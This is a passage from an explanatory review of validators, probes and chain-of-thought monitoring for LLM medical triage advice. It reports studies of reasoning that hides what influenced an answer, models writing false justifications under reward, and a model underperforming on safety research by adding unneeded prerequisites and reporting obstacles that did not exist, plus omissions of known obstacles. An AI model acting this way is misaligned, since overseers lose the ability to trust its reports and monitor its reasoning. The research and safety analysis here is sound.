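A larger, better-controlled test on medical questions supports the negative result. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied questions that Llama 3.1 8B answered correctly in at least six of ten attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe distinguished these failures from other failures with only 71.6% accuracy, compared with 66.7% for always guessing the more common kind. Liu tried 29 versions of steering on 1,273 exam questions, and none reliably improved accuracy.

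Steering changed 38% to 56% of the answers in the runs that Liu examined closely, and a vector for refusing requests worked as expected, so the edits clearly affected the model. Liu argues that the direction associated with failure overlaps heavily with directions the model needs to answer correctly, so steering along it also disrupts good reasoning. Steering along the part common to all failures lowered accuracy by 12.1 points. The refusal direction had almost no such overlap, which may be why refusal is easy to steer, although this compares only two behaviours.

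A small trained network that adjusted the activations case by case did better, correcting 140 answers and making 104 correct ones wrong, a gain of 2.8 points. Taking a majority vote over ten answers gained 7.4 points without changing the activations. Asking the model to criticise and refine its own answer corrected 133 and made 208 correct ones wrong, which adds to the evidence against self-review in models of this size.

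Steering did even worse on trivia. In *Detection Without Correction*, Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026) built steering vectors for seven models with up to 7 billion parameters, but steering corrected no wrong answers at any of the six strengths they tried. They edited only one layer at one position, so a broader edit might do more. Trivia is also an unfavourable test because steering a model towards truthfulness cannot supply a fact it never learned.

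*When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) notes that a fixed steering strength can be too strong for some inputs and too weak for others, and tries to predict whether steering will succeed. Some researchers instead intervene only when a detector indicates an error, as *Manifold-Guided Attention Steering* (2026) proposes. This limits the damage to right answers but doesn't eliminate it. In *LLM Reasoning as Trajectories* (2026), a probe flagged maths answers that seemed to be going wrong, and the researchers inserted text to prompt another reasoning step. This fixed 26 of the 90 wrong answers that the probe had flagged but spoiled 14 right ones.

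None of these studies steered a large commercial model, and none tested steering on cases chosen because the written reasoning contradicted the recommendation. The failures so far are good evidence against simple, fixed edits to small models, but they don't rule out learned edits or training guided by what probes find.

### Using the probe to escalate

Detection worked much better than correction in the triage study. The probe misclassified only 15 of the 400 cases, so it would have caught at least 64 of the 79 hazards Qwen missed, even if all 15 errors were among them, compared with 19 for the strongest steering vector. Basu and colleagues therefore suggest using a probe as an independent monitor that refers cases to a person.

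Such a monitor should look for danger in the case, and a fixed rule should then compare the result with the model's recommendation. If the probe indicates a hazard and the recommendation is to wait, the system escalates. Predicting directly whether the model's answer is wrong is much harder. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) planted mistakes in multi-step arithmetic. Probes detected them with an AUROC above 0.98 but were close to chance at predicting whether the final answer would be wrong. Some models recover from a bad step, and the probe's score did not predict when they had.

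Liu's probe for wrong medical answers had an AUROC of 0.610 on new questions. Withholding the 40% of answers it rated lowest raised accuracy on the rest by 5.5 points, which is useful but would give human reviewers a lot of work. In the five largest models that Roy and colleagues tested, the probabilities the model assigned to its own words predicted errors better than a probe did. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the AUROC was 0.752 using these probabilities and 0.671 using the probe. The probe, however, can flag likely errors before the model has written anything.

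A probe can also help choose among answers. Goel and colleagues had the model write several continuations whenever the probe flagged a likely error, then kept the one whose activations looked least like an error. On Llama 3.1 8B, this corrected four wrong answers and made no correct answers wrong. These numbers are very small, but the model wrote every continuation without any edits to its activations.

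The hazard probe would need testing on real messages before a hospital relied on it. Hazards made up 36% of the study's cases but only 6% of its real messages, and when hazards are rarer, false alarms make up a larger share of the messages flagged. Suppose, hypothetically, that a probe catches 90% of hazards and wrongly flags 5% of benign messages. In 1,000 messages with 60 hazards, it would flag 54 hazards and 47 benign messages, so nearly half of the escalations would be unnecessary.

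A monitor of this kind works like an input rule whose limits are learned from labelled examples, so it could also catch the asthma answers if its training labels were correct. It requires access to the model's activations. But the probe did almost as well at the earliest layer, so a text classifier trained on the same labelled messages might perform about as well without that access. The triage study did not compare the two.

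## Experiments on whether written reasoning shows what decided the answer

A comparison rule needs no access to activations, but it can detect only contradictions that appear in the model's text. If ChatGPT Health's explanations had left out ketoacidosis, or described the illness as mild, the same wrong letter would have passed the check. The rule's value therefore depends on how often a model's text reveals what led to its advice. Researchers have mostly studied this by introducing an influence on the answer and checking whether the reasoning mentions it.

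### Planting a hint

The usual experiment has four steps:

1. Researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. They ask again with a hint that favours a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B.
3. They keep only the questions on which the model switches to the hinted option, since the hint probably caused the switch.
4. They check whether the reasoning trace mentions the hint, usually by having another model read it.

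These experiments measure how often the reasoning mentions the hint when a model switches its answer. Anthropic ran the best-known version in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned a hint it had used in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%, according to the Brazilian magazine Exame (2026). These rates are low, but older models probably did worse. Chua and Evans (2025) found in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* that reasoning models mention such cues significantly more often than models without reasoning training.

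*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) repeated Anthropic's experiment on 12 open-weight reasoning models and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. The share of these cases in which the model mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Training method and model family predicted this rate better than model size did. The average was 53.9% for sycophancy hints, which suggest that somebody favours an answer. These hints are the closest to the friend's remark in the Mount Sinai test.

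These rates depend heavily on the method used to evaluate the traces. When Young applied three automatic methods to the same 10,276 cases, the overall rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points, and on sycophancy hints some of the methods agreed barely more often than chance. The rate also varies with the content of the hint. Young cites a test on logic puzzles in which DeepSeek R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. No single rate can therefore be applied to a case such as a friend's reassurance about an illness.

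Young also counted keywords and found that about 87.5% of the traces acknowledged the hint, compared with about 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this to mean that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in their output. A simpler explanation is that final answers are much shorter than the traces and omit most of their content. Either way, someone who sees only the visible explanation, as the Mount Sinai team did, may be reading the less informative text.

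### Influence without a mention

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that reasoning can be faithful without naming the hint. Any explanation in words leaves out most of what a model computes, so failing to mention the hint may show only that the explanation is incomplete. On the three small models they tested, the hint experiment labelled at least 80% of the reasoning traces unfaithful. They then ran other tests on those traces.

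One test replaced the reasoning with three dots. If the answer changed, the reasoning had contributed to the original answer. In many settings, this happened for more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful traces, and the highest share was 60%. Another test trained the model to forget one reasoning step at a time and checked whether its answer changed. For Llama 3.2 3B, at least half of the traces that this test could assess contained a step that changed the answer when the model was trained to forget it.

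Zaman and Srivastava also gave the models more attempts. Over 16 attempts, Gemma 3 4B mentioned the professor at least once on nearly 90% of questions, while the other two models stayed below 50%. For less conversational hints, such as a tag in the prompt's metadata, extra attempts hardly increased how often the models mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava interpret the rise for the professor hint as a sign that the reasoning was incomplete rather than unfaithful.

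But one mention in 16 attempts is a lenient standard. If each attempt has an independent probability *p* of mentioning the hint, the probability of at least one mention in *k* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*.

If each attempt has a 13% chance of mentioning the hint, there is about a 90% chance that at least one of 16 attempts will mention it. A validator checks only the one answer that the patient receives, so the chance for a single attempt is the relevant figure. The model that judged the traces was also unreliable. Only 36% of the mentions it reported were real, and it found only 31% of the real ones. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the first two tests on traces that contained no words from the hint and got the same results, but they report no such check for the repeated attempts.

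Their last experiment says the most about comparison rules. A hint can change the answer directly, or it can change the reasoning, which then changes the answer. Write *x* for the question, *x*ₕ for the question with the hint, *c* for the reasoning the model wrote without the hint, and *c*ₕ for the reasoning it wrote with the hint. If *p*(question, reasoning) is the probability of the hinted answer, then

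direct effect = average of *p*(*x*ₕ, *c*) − *p*(*x*, *c*)

indirect effect = average of *p*(*x*, *c*ₕ) − *p*(*x*, *c*).

To measure the hint's direct effect, the researchers added the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written without it. To measure the indirect effect, they removed the hint but kept the reasoning the model had written with it. They used only reasoning that didn't mention the hint. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was reliably above zero for all three models on every set of questions, so the hint had changed the reasoning in a way that made the hinted answer more likely. This effect was often about as large as the direct effect.

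This is good evidence that the reasoning affects the answer, but it also means that a rule comparing the two can miss errors that enter through the reasoning. Suppose a friend of the diabetic patient says that it is nothing serious. If the remark changes the answer directly, the explanation still names ketoacidosis while the letter changes to C, and the rule catches the conflict. If the remark changes the explanation first, the model describes a mild upset, C follows from that description, and the rule finds no conflict. By Zaman and Srivastava's standard, the second explanation is more faithful.

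### Models released in 2026

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports the newest detailed measurements, including a hint experiment on health questions called "Health Queries: Patient Opinion". The added opinion shifts Astra's answers, but the reasoning gives a rationale that appears independent of it, so a second model that reads only the reasoning has trouble telling that the opinion made any difference. Astra did worse on this test than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, even when OpenAI compared long traces of similar length.

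Astra's final answers, however, acknowledged the opinion more often than Sol's did. A rule that checked only the hidden trace could miss an influence acknowledged in the visible explanation, although in Young's models the trace acknowledged influences more often than the explanation did. It would be safer for a validator to check both, where the supplier allows it.

On most of OpenAI's other tests, the decline came from shorter traces, some of them empty or nearly empty. On a second health test, about missing evidence, the gap between the two models largely closed when OpenAI compared longer traces of similar length. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning, so a comparison rule may have very little text to compare with the answer.

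The text is also easier to control. OpenAI told the models to follow arbitrary rules in their reasoning, such as avoiding certain words. Among traces of 750 to 1,250 tokens, Astra complied in 60.9% and Sol in 16.1%. When told to think about anything except the question, Astra filled its trace with a description of a sunlit desk and a ceramic mug, then answered correctly, so its visible reasoning had nothing to do with the answer.

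Written reasoning can still help a checker. In OpenAI's tests, monitors that could read the reasoning did substantially better than monitors limited to actions and final outputs, and they generally improved as the reasoning got longer. But a model acting as monitor can miss more violations when it reads the reasoning as well as the actions, according to Exame's report on a British government test.

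Other developers report similar trends. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, reviewed what OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind publish about their models' reasoning. Google DeepMind describes the reasoning of Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than that of its past models, though still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised concerns about its most powerful models. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers publish five measures, but none of the three publishes all of them. Developers also mostly rely on private tests, which makes their results hard for outsiders to replicate.

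OpenAI has also described a case that arose without artificial hints. Its researchers noticed that Astra was doing poor work on safety research, adding unnecessary prerequisites and reporting obstacles that didn't exist. They then built matched coding tasks. Astra completed about 10% of the hidden requirements when the task description presented the work as safety research, and about 16% when it said capabilities research. According to the OpenAI report quoted by the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*, the reasoning in most of the original sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform. There may have been no such decision. Marcus Williams, one of the researchers, said they had no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. But the framing affected the work, and someone reading the reasoning would usually not have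 found out why.

### Detecting what is missing

A comparison rule looks for a conflict between two things in the text, so it can't find one when the model leaves either of them out. For example, a rule that searched for the word "ketoacidosis" would have missed the one excerpt of the five that doesn't name the condition. Omissions may be becoming more common in some kinds of work. OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when reporting what they had done, according to the system card that Mowshowitz quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

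In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) compared how well people and models notice different flaws in reasoning. They had a model write sound reasoning about 400 moral scenarios, each with a picture and a short text, then planted an omission, a contradiction or an invented detail in some of the reasoning. Each of 800 participants read one example and said whether it contained an error. Participants flagged 69.0% of the contradictions and 39.4% of the omissions, and wrongly flagged 15.5% of the sound examples.

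Six models showed the same pattern, detecting 70% to 94% of contradictions but only 30% to 68% of omissions. When the researchers gave a model the same examples five times, it caught the contradictions every time and the omissions in 28.4% of attempts.

Changing the instructions had little effect on the detection of contradictions or invented details, but a large effect on the detection of omissions. The table gives the published rates, then applies them to a hypothetical batch of 1,000 traces, where 100 omit a necessary step and 900 are sound.

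| Instruction to the checking model | Omissions detected | Sound traces wrongly flagged | Omissions caught in the batch | False alarms in the batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General question about errors | 31% | 20% | 31 | 180 |
| List of error types | 79% | 20% | 79 | 180 |
| Specific request to look for omissions | 90% | 50% | 90 | 450 |

Giving the checker a list of error types more than doubles the number of omissions it finds without adding false alarms. The specific request finds only 11 more omissions and adds 270 false alarms. If a nurse reviewed each flag, that would mean about 25 extra reviews for each extra omission found.

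These rates may not hold for medical text. Moral scenarios leave more room for disagreement about which steps are necessary, and some participants may have accepted a gap because the missing step seemed obvious. A medical guideline can be more definite. If it states that raised carbon dioxide matters in an asthma attack, a program can check whether an explanation mentions the carbon dioxide reading. But a program that already has the reading could apply an input rule to it without using the explanation.

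A person who reviews the explanations can miss the same gaps. Participants who missed an error trusted the system about as much as those who had read sound reasoning. Confident wording also reduced error detection, from 47.0% with the original wording to 40.5%. ChatGPT Health's explanations for the asthma patient mentioned the reassuring signs each time, and a reviewer who had only the explanation would have to notice which worrying signs it left out.

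### When the check becomes a reward

A working validator produces a verdict on every answer, which a developer could use as a training reward. The model could then earn the reward by changing its reasoning instead of its advice, as with agreement rewards. This can happen without any intent to deceive, because training reinforces whatever passes the check.

A rule that looked for the word "ketoacidosis" would flag at least four of ChatGPT Health's five wrong answers to the diabetes case. If training then taught the model to omit the word whenever it chose C, the rule would flag none of the same five wrong answers, and a hospital that tracked only the number of flags would record an improvement.

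Davies and Bearman describe the same danger in more advanced systems, where penalising specific content in the reasoning pushes models to hide bad intentions rather than change their behaviour. The reasoning would then become less informative for human reviewers and other monitors, as well as for the rule that supplied the reward.

A model's reasoning can stop being a reliable record of why it chose an answer even when only the answer is rewarded. In another part of its 2025 study, Anthropic rewarded models for choosing wrong answers that the hints pointed to. Exame reports that the models often wrote false justifications for those answers, and Young puts the share of traces that mentioned the hint below 2%.

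OpenAI said in 2026 that it was "fairly confident" no significant grading pressure acted directly on Astra's reasoning. But it found that Astra's control over its reasoning increased during reinforcement learning, and it was still investigating the cause when it released the model. OpenAI monitors the reasoning, including during training runs, and people can stop the work when a monitor raises an alarm. Using a monitor's verdict to stop or escalate a case doesn't reward the model for writing text that passes.

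Zaman and Srivastava warn that rewarding a model for mentioning its influences could train it to recite planted hints without necessarily making it report the influences that matter in real use.

A developer can still train the model on the flagged cases by rewarding it for choosing the same letter as physicians, without scoring its explanation. Flags could fall because the wording changed, so the developer would need to measure under-triage against physicians' letters on new cases to find out whether the advice had improved. A hospital that can't retrain the model but rewrites its prompt until the flags stop would need the same test.

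## How a rule-based validator works, tried on published triage answers

A hospital that can't retrain a chatbot can still run a program on each answer before the patient sees it. Jones's proposal specifies only the final test, which looks for a danger in the reasoning and a mild recommendation. Before that, the program has to turn a patient's message and a paragraph of prose into categories. For the Mount Sinai answers, it could work like this:

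1. Split the answer into the explanation and the letter.
2. Extract claims from the explanation, such as "ketoacidosis: likely" or "respiratory failure: absent".
3. Extract facts from the patient's message, such as "type 1 diabetes" or "ketones: 2.8".
4. Convert the letter to an urgency from 1 (A) to 4 (D). In a table that clinicians have written, look up the lowest acceptable urgency for each claim and each fact.
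5. Flag the answer if its urgency is below any of those minimums.
6. Release an unflagged answer. For a flagged one, override the letter or escalate the case to a person, and record which rule fired and why.

Write *u* for the urgency of the letter, *m*(*c*) for the minimum that the table gives for a claim *c*, and *n*(*f*) for the minimum it gives for a fact *f*. A comparison rule flags the answer if

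*u* < the largest *m*(*c*) among the claims in the explanation,

and an input rule flags it if

*u* < the largest *n*(*f*) among the facts in the message.

If the explanation calls ketoacidosis likely, *m* is 4. Letter C gives *u* = 3, so the comparison rule flags the answer.

Only some of these steps are deterministic in practice.

| Step | Fixed code is enough if | It usually takes a model if |
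|---|---|---|
| Find the recommendation | the answer ends in a letter | the advice is in prose |
| Extract claims | the rule looks for listed phrases, or the model fills in a form | the explanation is ordinary prose and its meaning matters |
| Extract facts | the values come from a medical record with units | the patient describes them |
| Look up minimums and compare | always | never |
| Release, override or escalate | always | never |

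The validator is only as repeatable as its least repeatable step, and even finding the recommendation, supposedly the easy part, can produce different results. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), the later version of the Macquarie replication, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues had two models convert free-text advice into one of the four letters. The models disagreed on 11.5% of the answers, and on a sample weighted towards difficult cases they agreed on only 13 of 24. A physician then checked what 15 contested answers literally recommended, and agreed with both models on ten of them and with only one model on the other five.

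A developer can avoid extraction by making the model answer in fixed fields, which ordinary code then checks against the rules. Temporal's *Post-LLM guardrail with hard-rule overrides*, a worked example from a workflow software company, does this for the moderation of users' posts. A triage model could likewise list the conditions it suspects and mark each as likely, possible or excluded. But the same model would fill in the fields and choose the letter, so it might leave ketoacidosis off the list whenever it was inclined to choose C. The fields would also change the text before the letter, and the Macquarie experiments showed how much the format can affect the answer.

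Both kinds of rule can only make advice more urgent. Similarly, Temporal's rules can change a verdict to "block" but never to "safe". A validator with only such rules can't correct the 83 answers in which ChatGPT Health sent patients who only needed home care to a doctor. Correcting those would take rules that set a maximum urgency.

### Comparison rules on the ten excerpts

The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* includes excerpts from five under-triaged answers for each of the two patients. The table shows how many excerpts each comparison rule would flag.

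| Condition, when the letter is not D | Diabetes | Asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Contains "ketoacidosis" | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contains "ketoacidosis" or "DKA" | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contains "respiratory failure" | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Affirms respiratory failure | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Contains "life-threatening" | 0 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Contains "unstable" | 1 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Affirms that the condition is unstable or can get worse | 4 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

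The rule for ketoacidosis works well once it includes the abbreviation DKA, since only one excerpt spells out the word. But in three of the four excerpts it flags, the wording is only that DKA "can progress" or "can escalate". A reader infers that the patient has it, but a program that looked for a stated diagnosis might miss these excerpts. Matching the abbreviation catches them, but it would also flag a reassuring answer to a healthy diabetic that mentioned how quickly DKA can progress.

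The keyword rule for respiratory failure flags two asthma answers, but both excerpts mention the condition only to say that the patient is "not" in "obvious" respiratory failure. The same rule would flag an answer telling someone with a cold that they showed no sign of respiratory failure. Fixed code can handle simple negation. NegEx, which Wendy Chapman and colleagues published in 2001 for searching clinical notes, looks for phrases such as "no evidence of" near a medical term. When the rule accounts for negation, it flags none of the five.

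Negation is harder to handle in the asthma quotation from the study's main text. In "you're not ventilating well", "not" is part of the description of the danger, and "don't prove immediate respiratory failure" neither affirms the condition nor rules it out. A rule writer could add a third category for dangers that the explanation leaves open and require D for them. That would flag this answer, and perhaps the two containing "not in obvious respiratory failure". But it would probably flag many harmless answers too, because models hedge so often.

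A rule that looks for findings instead of diagnoses may work better. For example, a rule that required D whenever an explanation mentioned raised carbon dioxide in an asthma attack would flag the main-text quotation, but none of the five excerpts, which don't mention carbon dioxide.

These counts could change with the full answers, because each excerpt is only a sentence or two from an explanation of up to 150 words. The diabetes excerpt that the DKA rule misses includes the warning "this picture can worsen", which seems to refer to an earlier sentence that may well name the condition. In the peer review file for *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, the team told reviewers it would deposit all the model's responses in a public archive. Running the rules on all 960 responses would also show how often they flag good answers, which can't be measured from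 ten selected failures.

The Macquarie replication offers possible examples of those false alarms. When the diabetic patient reported only symptoms, the models' prose answers named ketoacidosis but recommended same-day care. A validator that mapped this advice to C would flag those answers. Fraile Navarro and colleagues had a physician review two answers to the symptoms-only emergency cases, and the physician considered C appropriate and the advice safe in both.

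### Input rules on measured values

For the asthma answers, a hospital could write an input rule that requires D when a patient with an asthma attack has carbon dioxide above 45 mmHg and peak flow below 70% of personal best. The patient's carbon dioxide was 46 mmHg and peak flow was 62% of personal best, so the rule applies to all 16 variants with measurements. It changes the 13 wrong letters to D and leaves the three right ones unchanged.

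The rule depends on a margin of only 1 mmHg, though, because the usual normal range for carbon dioxide ends at about 45 mmHg. Peak flow alone wouldn't be enough, because asthma action plans usually put the emergency zone below 50% of personal best.

The diabetic patient's results are even closer to the diagnostic thresholds. The usual criteria for diagnosing ketoacidosis are a blood ketone level of at least 3.0 millimoles per litre together with a pH below 7.3 or bicarbonate below 18. Her ketones were 2.8, her pH was 7.31 and her bicarbonate was exactly 18, so a rule that copied these criteria would flag none of the five wrong answers. The supplement describes her results as meeting the diagnostic criteria. *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* (2026), the Mount Sinai team's longer justification of its labels, instead bases the emergency label on where her illness is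 heading, "whether or not the lab values have crossed formal diagnostic thresholds".

This is a good argument for using both kinds of rule. ChatGPT Health classified borderline results as early or mild ketoacidosis, which the strict input rule does not do. The comparison rule can use that classification even though the model's recommendation didn't reflect it. If the hospital instead sets the ketone limit at 2.5, the input rule flags all five answers and the comparison rule adds no further flags.

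Of the 33 under-triaged emergency answers, 18 came from cases with measurements (13 asthma and five diabetic ketoacidosis, or DKA), so rules on measured values could correct at most those 18. Correcting all 18 would leave 15 of the 64 emergency answers under-triaged and lower the under-triage rate from 51.6% to 23.4%. Even if it flagged all five DKA failures, the DKA comparison rule alone would lower the rate only to 43.8%.

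The figure of 18 overstates the evidence because the measurements are the same in every variant, so each input rule corrects either all of a patient's wrong answers or none of them. In effect, the exercise tests the rules on two patients, using limits chosen by someone who already knows the right answer.

The other vignettes show how hard it would be to set limits for medicine in general. The rules in this table are illustrative, but the patients and accepted letters come from *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards*.

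| Patient | Illustrative rule | Does it fire? | Accepted letters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low sodium (124) after starting a diuretic, fully alert | Sodium below 125: require D | Yes | C or D |
| Mild headache, blood pressure 196/112 | Blood pressure above 180/120: require D | Only if one of the two numbers is enough | C or D |
| Kidney disease, potassium 5.9 | Potassium 6.0 or more: require D | No | C or D |
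| Black stool after two weeks of ibuprofen | Bleeding score above 1: require D | Yes (score 6) | C or D |
| Blood in urine the day after a half-marathon | Red cells in urine: require at least B | Yes | A |

The runner's case is a false alarm. Guidelines advise against testing urine for blood after vigorous exercise, so the rule would need an exception for recent exercise, and then more exceptions for other circumstances.

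In the Mount Sinai study, changing C to D in the first four cases would count as correct because the physicians accepted either letter, but it could still be the wrong thing to do. According to the American cardiology guideline quoted in the team's document, there is "no indication for referral to the emergency department" for very high blood pressure without organ damage. The team argues in the same document that D is defensible because a chatbot can't examine the patient to rule out such damage. A validator that always returned D in these cases would be marked correct every time, while sending people to hospital against the guideline.

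A single value can also be misleading. The Mount Sinai team regards a potassium of 5.9 alone as probably a C, but D is defensible because the patient's creatinine has risen from 1.6 to 1.9, which suggests a new kidney injury. A rule would need the potassium and both creatinine results.

Published scores can spare rule writers some of this work. The Glasgow-Blatchford score for bleeding in the upper gut gives the ibuprofen patient one point for black stool, four for raised urea nitrogen and one for low haemoglobin. Under guidelines, early discharge is an option only at scores of 0 or 1. But a score can be the wrong tool. A patient whose arm went numb twice in a week scores only about 1 on the ABCD2 stroke score, and the British guideline forbids using that score to decide how urgently to refer someone. A programmer who coded the score from a textbook as a triage rule would be going against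 the guideline.

### Symptom rules for the remaining fifteen

All 15 failures without measurements concern the asthmatic patient. A rule could require D for anyone with asthma who is still wheezing after 12 hours and four uses of a rescue inhaler. It would flag all 15 answers.

Whether those flags are correct depends on this patient's label, which is disputed. Fraile Navarro and colleagues report that the models' prose answers advised going to urgent care or the emergency department within hours. If that advice is right, the rule produces 15 false alarms, at least on a scale that has no letter for same-day care.

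In two other cases, the Mount Sinai team itself treats symptoms as weaker grounds for D. For the kidney patient who reports leg cramps but has no test results, *Clinical Guidelines Evidence for Vignette Gold Standards* supports C because "without evidence of danger, D is not justified". Similarly, it argues that the diuretic patient's nausea and lightheadedness call for an urgent blood test, and that the sodium of 124 then strengthens the case for hospital. By that reasoning, a symptom rule should often require a test instead of an emergency visit.

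Symptom rules that can only raise urgency would also add to ChatGPT Health's errors where it is already too cautious. For patients who could have stayed at home, it recommended overly urgent care in 61 of 64 answers without measurements and 22 of 64 with them. For patients who needed a doctor within two days, it recommended the emergency department in 25 of 80 answers without measurements and 10 of 80 with them.

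An option with fewer drawbacks is to request the missing information. If a message mentions type 1 diabetes, thirst and nausea but no ketone reading, the validator could hold the answer and request one. Fraile Navarro's team points out that a patient with an established diagnosis would normally have a glucose reading available. An asthmatic with a peak flow meter could supply a peak flow reading. The validator could then apply a rule based on measured values instead of symptoms, though few people can measure their carbon dioxide at home, and that value mattered most in the asthma rule.

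### Repeatability and audit

Supporters of validators usually give three reasons for them. They are repeatable, people can audit them, and they don't share the model's errors.

The validator's fixed steps always give the same result for the same input. ChatGPT Health gave the diabetic patient with laboratory results the right triage letter 11 times and the wrong one five times, although her medical facts never changed. An input rule on ketones would have given the same result all 16 times.

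ChatGPT Health sometimes displays a "Help is available" banner with a link to a crisis line, but Mount Sinai's tests with scenarios about suicidal patients showed that the banner appears unpredictably. The team wrote seven scenarios, each with and without measurements, and tested each of the resulting 14 vignettes in 16 variants. The banner appeared in only 4 of the 14 vignettes. For one patient, it appeared in all 16 answers without laboratory results and in none of the 16 with normal results. For another, it appeared in all 16 answers with measurements and in 7 of the 16 without. The 16 messages without measurements differed only in the patient's race and sex, obstacles to care, and whether they included a remark from a friend or relative. The study doesn't establish what triggers the banner, but a fixed rule that checked only the patient's description of suicidal thoughts would have treated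 all 16 alike.

A rule can be consistently wrong. One that searched for the word "suicide" would always miss a patient who wrote only "wish I wouldn't wake up", whereas an erratic safeguard catches some of these cases. The fixed rule's error is easier to find and fix because it is consistent, but somebody has to look for it.

When a rule fires, the decision is easy to audit. In Temporal's example, a user praises a product and adds an email address. The model rates the post as safe, a rule blocks it because of the address, and the record keeps the rule's reason and the model's original reasoning. A triage record could be just as short: type 1 diabetes, ketones 2.8 against a limit of 2.5, letter changed from C to D. If a clinician later thinks the limit is wrong, the hospital can rerun old cases with a new limit and count how many answers change before adopting it. If a model extracted the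 claims, an auditor can compare them with the text but can't find out why the model read it that way.

A rule that doesn't fire leaves much less to audit. A validator that relied on a version of the respiratory failure rule that handles negation would have released all five asthma answers in the supplement without flagging them. To find missing rules, someone has to read a sample of the released answers, as Jones also proposed.

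### Whether the errors are separate

The probability that bad advice gets through is

P(model errs) × P(validator misses | model errs).

In general, the second factor depends on how the validator does on the cases the model gets wrong. If the two kinds of error were independent, this factor would equal the validator's ordinary miss rate, and two fairly good systems would together make a very good one.

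A classic experiment with conventional software showed that programs written separately can still fail on the same inputs. John Knight and Nancy Leveson (1986) had students at two American universities write 27 versions of a program from a single specification. The program had to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and the researchers ran each version on a million test inputs. Most versions were very reliable, and six never failed. Yet at least two versions failed together on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many as expected if the versions had failed independently. On two inputs, eight versions failed. Many of the programmers had trouble with the same parts of the problem.

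A comparison rule depends more directly on the model, because one of its inputs is the model's explanation. In the Mount Sinai data, a comparison rule for ketoacidosis misses at least 28 of the model's 33 emergency errors (85%), and rules on measured values miss at least 15 (45%). Rules on measured values don't depend on the explanation but, like the model, they depend on what the patient reports.

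Rule writers and evaluators can also share a specification, as Knight and Leveson's programmers did. If the physicians who labelled the symptoms-only asthma case as D also wrote the validator's rules, the validator's answer would match their label. If that label were wrong, the validator would be wrong too, and testing it against the physicians' labels would not reveal the error.

The risk is greater when a second language model extracts the claims or judges the answer. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts from GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77 between their errors. It cites earlier work that gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. Part of the 0.77 is unavoidable, since forecasters who all say 50% on every question make identical errors, but the paper still concludes that asking all three models tells you only slightly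 more than asking one.

To see what correlation does to a check, suppose a model gets 10% of cases wrong and a second model gets 10% wrong when it judges the same cases. If *p* is that error rate and *ρ* is the correlation between the errors, both are wrong in a share of cases equal to

*p*² + *ρp*(1 − *p*).

With no correlation, that is 1% of cases. With a correlation of 0.77, it is 7.9%, so the second model would catch only about a fifth of the first one's errors. This is an illustration, not an estimate, because the 0.77 describes errors in forecasts rather than whether triage letters are right or wrong.

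Using a checker from another company may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one pair of models, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between the two. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so improving the models may not make them better at checking one another.

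*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) found that all 37 of its models got the same 160 questions wrong, out of more than 12,000 in a test of general knowledge and reasoning. Each question had nine wrong options. On one question, all 37 models chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 of them did. The answer key may be wrong on a few of these questions, in which case the models were right.

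The symptoms-only asthma case raises the same problem in triage, since ChatGPT Health and the Macquarie models mostly chose C. If D is correct, a second model would often approve the mistake, but the models may instead agree because C is correct. A hospital can't tell from their agreement which answer is correct, whereas a rule that requires D at least makes someone's decision explicit.

### Checkers in aircraft and cars

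Engineers have long put simple checkers around complicated systems. In the Simplex architecture, which Lui Sha described in *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001), a sophisticated controller normally runs the machine, with a simpler, thoroughly verified one as backup. A decision module monitors the machine's state and switches to the simple controller if the machine is about to leave the region from which that controller can recover. Sha's example is the Boeing 777, whose backup flight controller used control laws from the older 747.

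Designers of self-driving cars use a related pattern called doer/checker. A complicated "doer" plans the car's path, and a simpler "checker" tests whether the path stays within safety limits, such as a minimum distance from obstacles. If the path breaks a limit, the checker stops the doer and the car switches to a safe manoeuvre. Engineers can concentrate their verification on the checker, because its job is much easier than driving.

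Both patterns support input rules more than comparison rules. Simplex monitors the aircraft's speed and attitude rather than the sophisticated controller's explanation for moving a flap. A car's checker needs independent obstacle data. If it relied on the doer's list, it would approve a path through any pedestrian the doer had missed, much as a comparison rule approves a non-urgent answer that follows a non-urgent explanation. The comparison rule has some value as an extra alarm, but it isn't what made these designs safe.

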